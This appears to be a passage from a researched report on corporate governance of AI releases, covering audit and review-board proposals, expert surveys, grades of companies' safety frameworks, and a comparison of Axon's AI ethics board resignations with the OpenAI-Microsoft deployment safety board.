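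An auditor could take a list of every live test in the past year and check that each one that needed a review had received it, but would not decide whether to release GPT-4. If Microsoft had shared its list, such a check could have alerted OpenAI's directors to the Indian test without an employee mentioning it after a meeting. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work down, depends on the auditors' skill and can fall under the control of the senior managers it is supposed to check. A follow-up paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), covers practical problems such as how often to audit and how to keep auditors independent without exposing company secrets.

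Other researchers would start the review earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' use of their own models, proposes that a team of technical and governance staff write a report and that an independent board make the final decision on internal deployment. At OpenAI, executives make the decision, with advice from staff. The primer suggests that outside experts could form the board, but the company would still appoint them, so their independence would depend on the terms of appointment.

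*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why outsiders cannot easily check such decisions. Most legal duties begin when a company releases a system externally, and internal use produces no comparable public signal. The Indian test reached the public, but it was almost as hard to see as internal use because it was unannounced.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set the most demanding standard in *Who Can Say No?*. They studied fifty older safeguards, including stock-exchange trading halts and the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line. They ask every developer to publish four things about its power to stop a system: a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Without such a stop, they consider the authority only a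 claim.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes fairly close, with a named chair, a dated agreement with California and two reported requests to hold back a model. Neither request showed whether the committee could overrule an unwilling executive. The DSB has little that would count beyond a founding year.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather people judge a board by how many decisions changed after a challenge than by how many releases it stops. They also want companies to record the evidence, the objections and the decision-maker before acting. Such a record would have settled most of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

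### What experts say they want

The best-known survey on the subject found strong support for reviews before release. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities, nonprofits and a few other organisations, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, respondents rated 50 statements about what leading developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

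Some 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess a model's risks before deploying it, and nobody disagreed. The average rating was 1.9. Outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities also had 98% support. People who worked for AI developers were more favourable than the rest, averaging 1.54 across all 50 statements, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

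The researchers chose people to invite for their knowledge of the field, so the percentages do not describe AI experts in general. People who care about safety may also have been more likely to reply. Still, about 50 people supported risk assessment before deployment, and they would be a majority of the 92 people invited even if everyone who did not reply had disagreed.

The survey is much less useful on the powers of boards, because it covered which practices developers should adopt but not whether a review body should be able to overrule a chief executive. Respondents also agreed less with statements that were closer to the disputed cases. About 14% disagreed that developers should treat updates much like new models, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey. The same question arose with GPT-4 Turbo six months later.

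A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), collected experts' comments as well as ratings. Many said the value of a pre-development risk assessment would depend on who carried it out and what data they could see. Some worried it could become "security theatre". These comments support the design papers' emphasis on independence and information, but they too are opinions and don't measure what boards achieve.

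### How graders score the written rules

Companies have documented who makes decisions more clearly than who can object to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on risk governance, which covers decision-making, challenges to decisions, audit and oversight by directors.

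| Criterion | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Risk committee of directors | 90% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 25% | 49% |

OpenAI also scored 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but only 50% for challenge, partly because leaders can decide without the group. A company that adopted the best governance rules found among the twelve would score 75%, so most of the missing rules already exist at another AI company.

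Stelling and colleagues based these scores only on what companies promise in their written frameworks, so OpenAI's score does not reflect the stronger powers that the SSC has under the agreement with California. They point out that a company with a vague framework may have good internal practices, and the reverse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The index did not cover Microsoft. Three of the four indicators behind this grade concern whistleblowing, so the grade provides little evidence about who can stop a release.

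In its written recommendations, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Because companies can change their policies in this way, a board's power to stop a release may not last if it exists only in company policy.

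Both sets of graders concluded that executives keep too much discretion, but their assessments are not fully independent. The institute assessed safety frameworks with indicators that Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, had developed, and it used some of SaferAI's evidence, although different people assigned the grades.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

The fullest public account of a company overriding its AI ethics board concerns Axon, which makes Taser electric-shock weapons and police body cameras. This case also began with a proposed pilot. Axon's AI Ethics Board, made up of outside academics, lawyers, campaigners and former police officers, could only advise, but it had some influence. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon followed the board's advice to keep facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool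 for collecting data from social media.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), an account by nine former board members and staff of New York University's Policing Project, reports that the board spent more than a year on the proposal. The board decided to consider only a pilot limited to situations in which police faced a person too dangerous to approach. Officers in that position often use guns, because a Taser reaches at most 25 feet.

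The members first designed the safest pilot they could. A person would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Nearly all the members also wanted local legislators to authorise its use. Then they voted on whether Axon should run the pilot, assuming that it adopted every safeguard.

The board voted eight to four against the trial. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify trying the weapon in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority took the potential to save lives seriously but doubted that police forces would obey the rules. They also worried about what would follow the trial, which was designed for an ideal police force. If it succeeded, Axon could sell the weapon to many of the country's 18,000 agencies. Boards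 have good reason to review small trials, because a trial is often the first step towards a product that is hard to stop.

The vote took place in May 2022, according to a Policing Project press release (2023). On 24 May, a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never evaluated that use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

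Axon acknowledged in its announcement, as Police Magazine reproduced it, that a majority of the board had advised against proceeding. This confirms the main fact in the former members' account.

Nine of the twelve members resigned. Some accounts say the board had eleven or thirteen members, but the resignation statement and the later report, which are better sources, both support twelve. Eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it. That member probably objected to the school plan, or to the way Axon had bypassed the board, rather than to every Taser drone.

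Smith paused the project on Sunday 5 June, after one member had told Reuters about the coming resignations (Al Arabiya English, *Axon halts Taser drone work*, 2022). The nine published their statement the next day. Smith said that he had wanted to start a conversation and that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022). He had a point, since the board had not yet given Axon its full reasons. But he knew the result of the vote, and he could have discussed the product with the board before announcing it.

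By April 2023, after the pause, Axon was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use, The Markup reported. It had not shipped any Taser drones by then. Axon had also replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its own executive vice presidents. The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the board's vote had not done, but the members could resign only once, and the council that replaced them was less independent.

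### How the DSB compares

Axon's board had less formal power than the DSB, if OpenAI was right that the DSB approved deployments. But the members of Axon's board had more freedom to object in public. They had careers elsewhere, and under the 2019 terms Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or about $15,000 for a year with two meetings. An OpenAI employee who resigned in protest could lose a salary and might put valuable shares at risk, as Kokotajlo did.

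Axon also told its board about the drone a year before the vote, whereas Microsoft began the Indian test without a review. Axon's case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company rejects advice than of what happens when a board never hears of a test. Both companies, though, skipped a promised consultation, and no rule set a penalty for doing so.

| Feature | Axon's board | DSB: documented | DSB: undocumented |
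|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outside experts, paid by Axon | Joint body of two companies | Who the members were and who chose them |
| Information | Consulted Axon staff and did its own research | Staff prepared files on risks and safeguards | Whether it could inspect either company's live tests |
| Binding decisions | No | OpenAI wrote that it approved deployments | How it voted and who could overrule it |
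| Start of a review | Axon promised to consult it before such announcements | Capability threshold, then review before first release or downstream deployment | Who judged whether a model qualified |
| Protection from dismissal | Unclear | Nothing | Whether a company could replace members or close the board |

The rule for when the DSB had to conduct a review was the board's strongest feature on paper, but the board depended on others to apply it, as the test in India and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo showed.

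The lack of any known protection from closure may also have mattered. When Axon's board collapsed, nine people announced it and then published their reasons. The DSB disappeared from the companies' published rules, and no similar statement about it is known.
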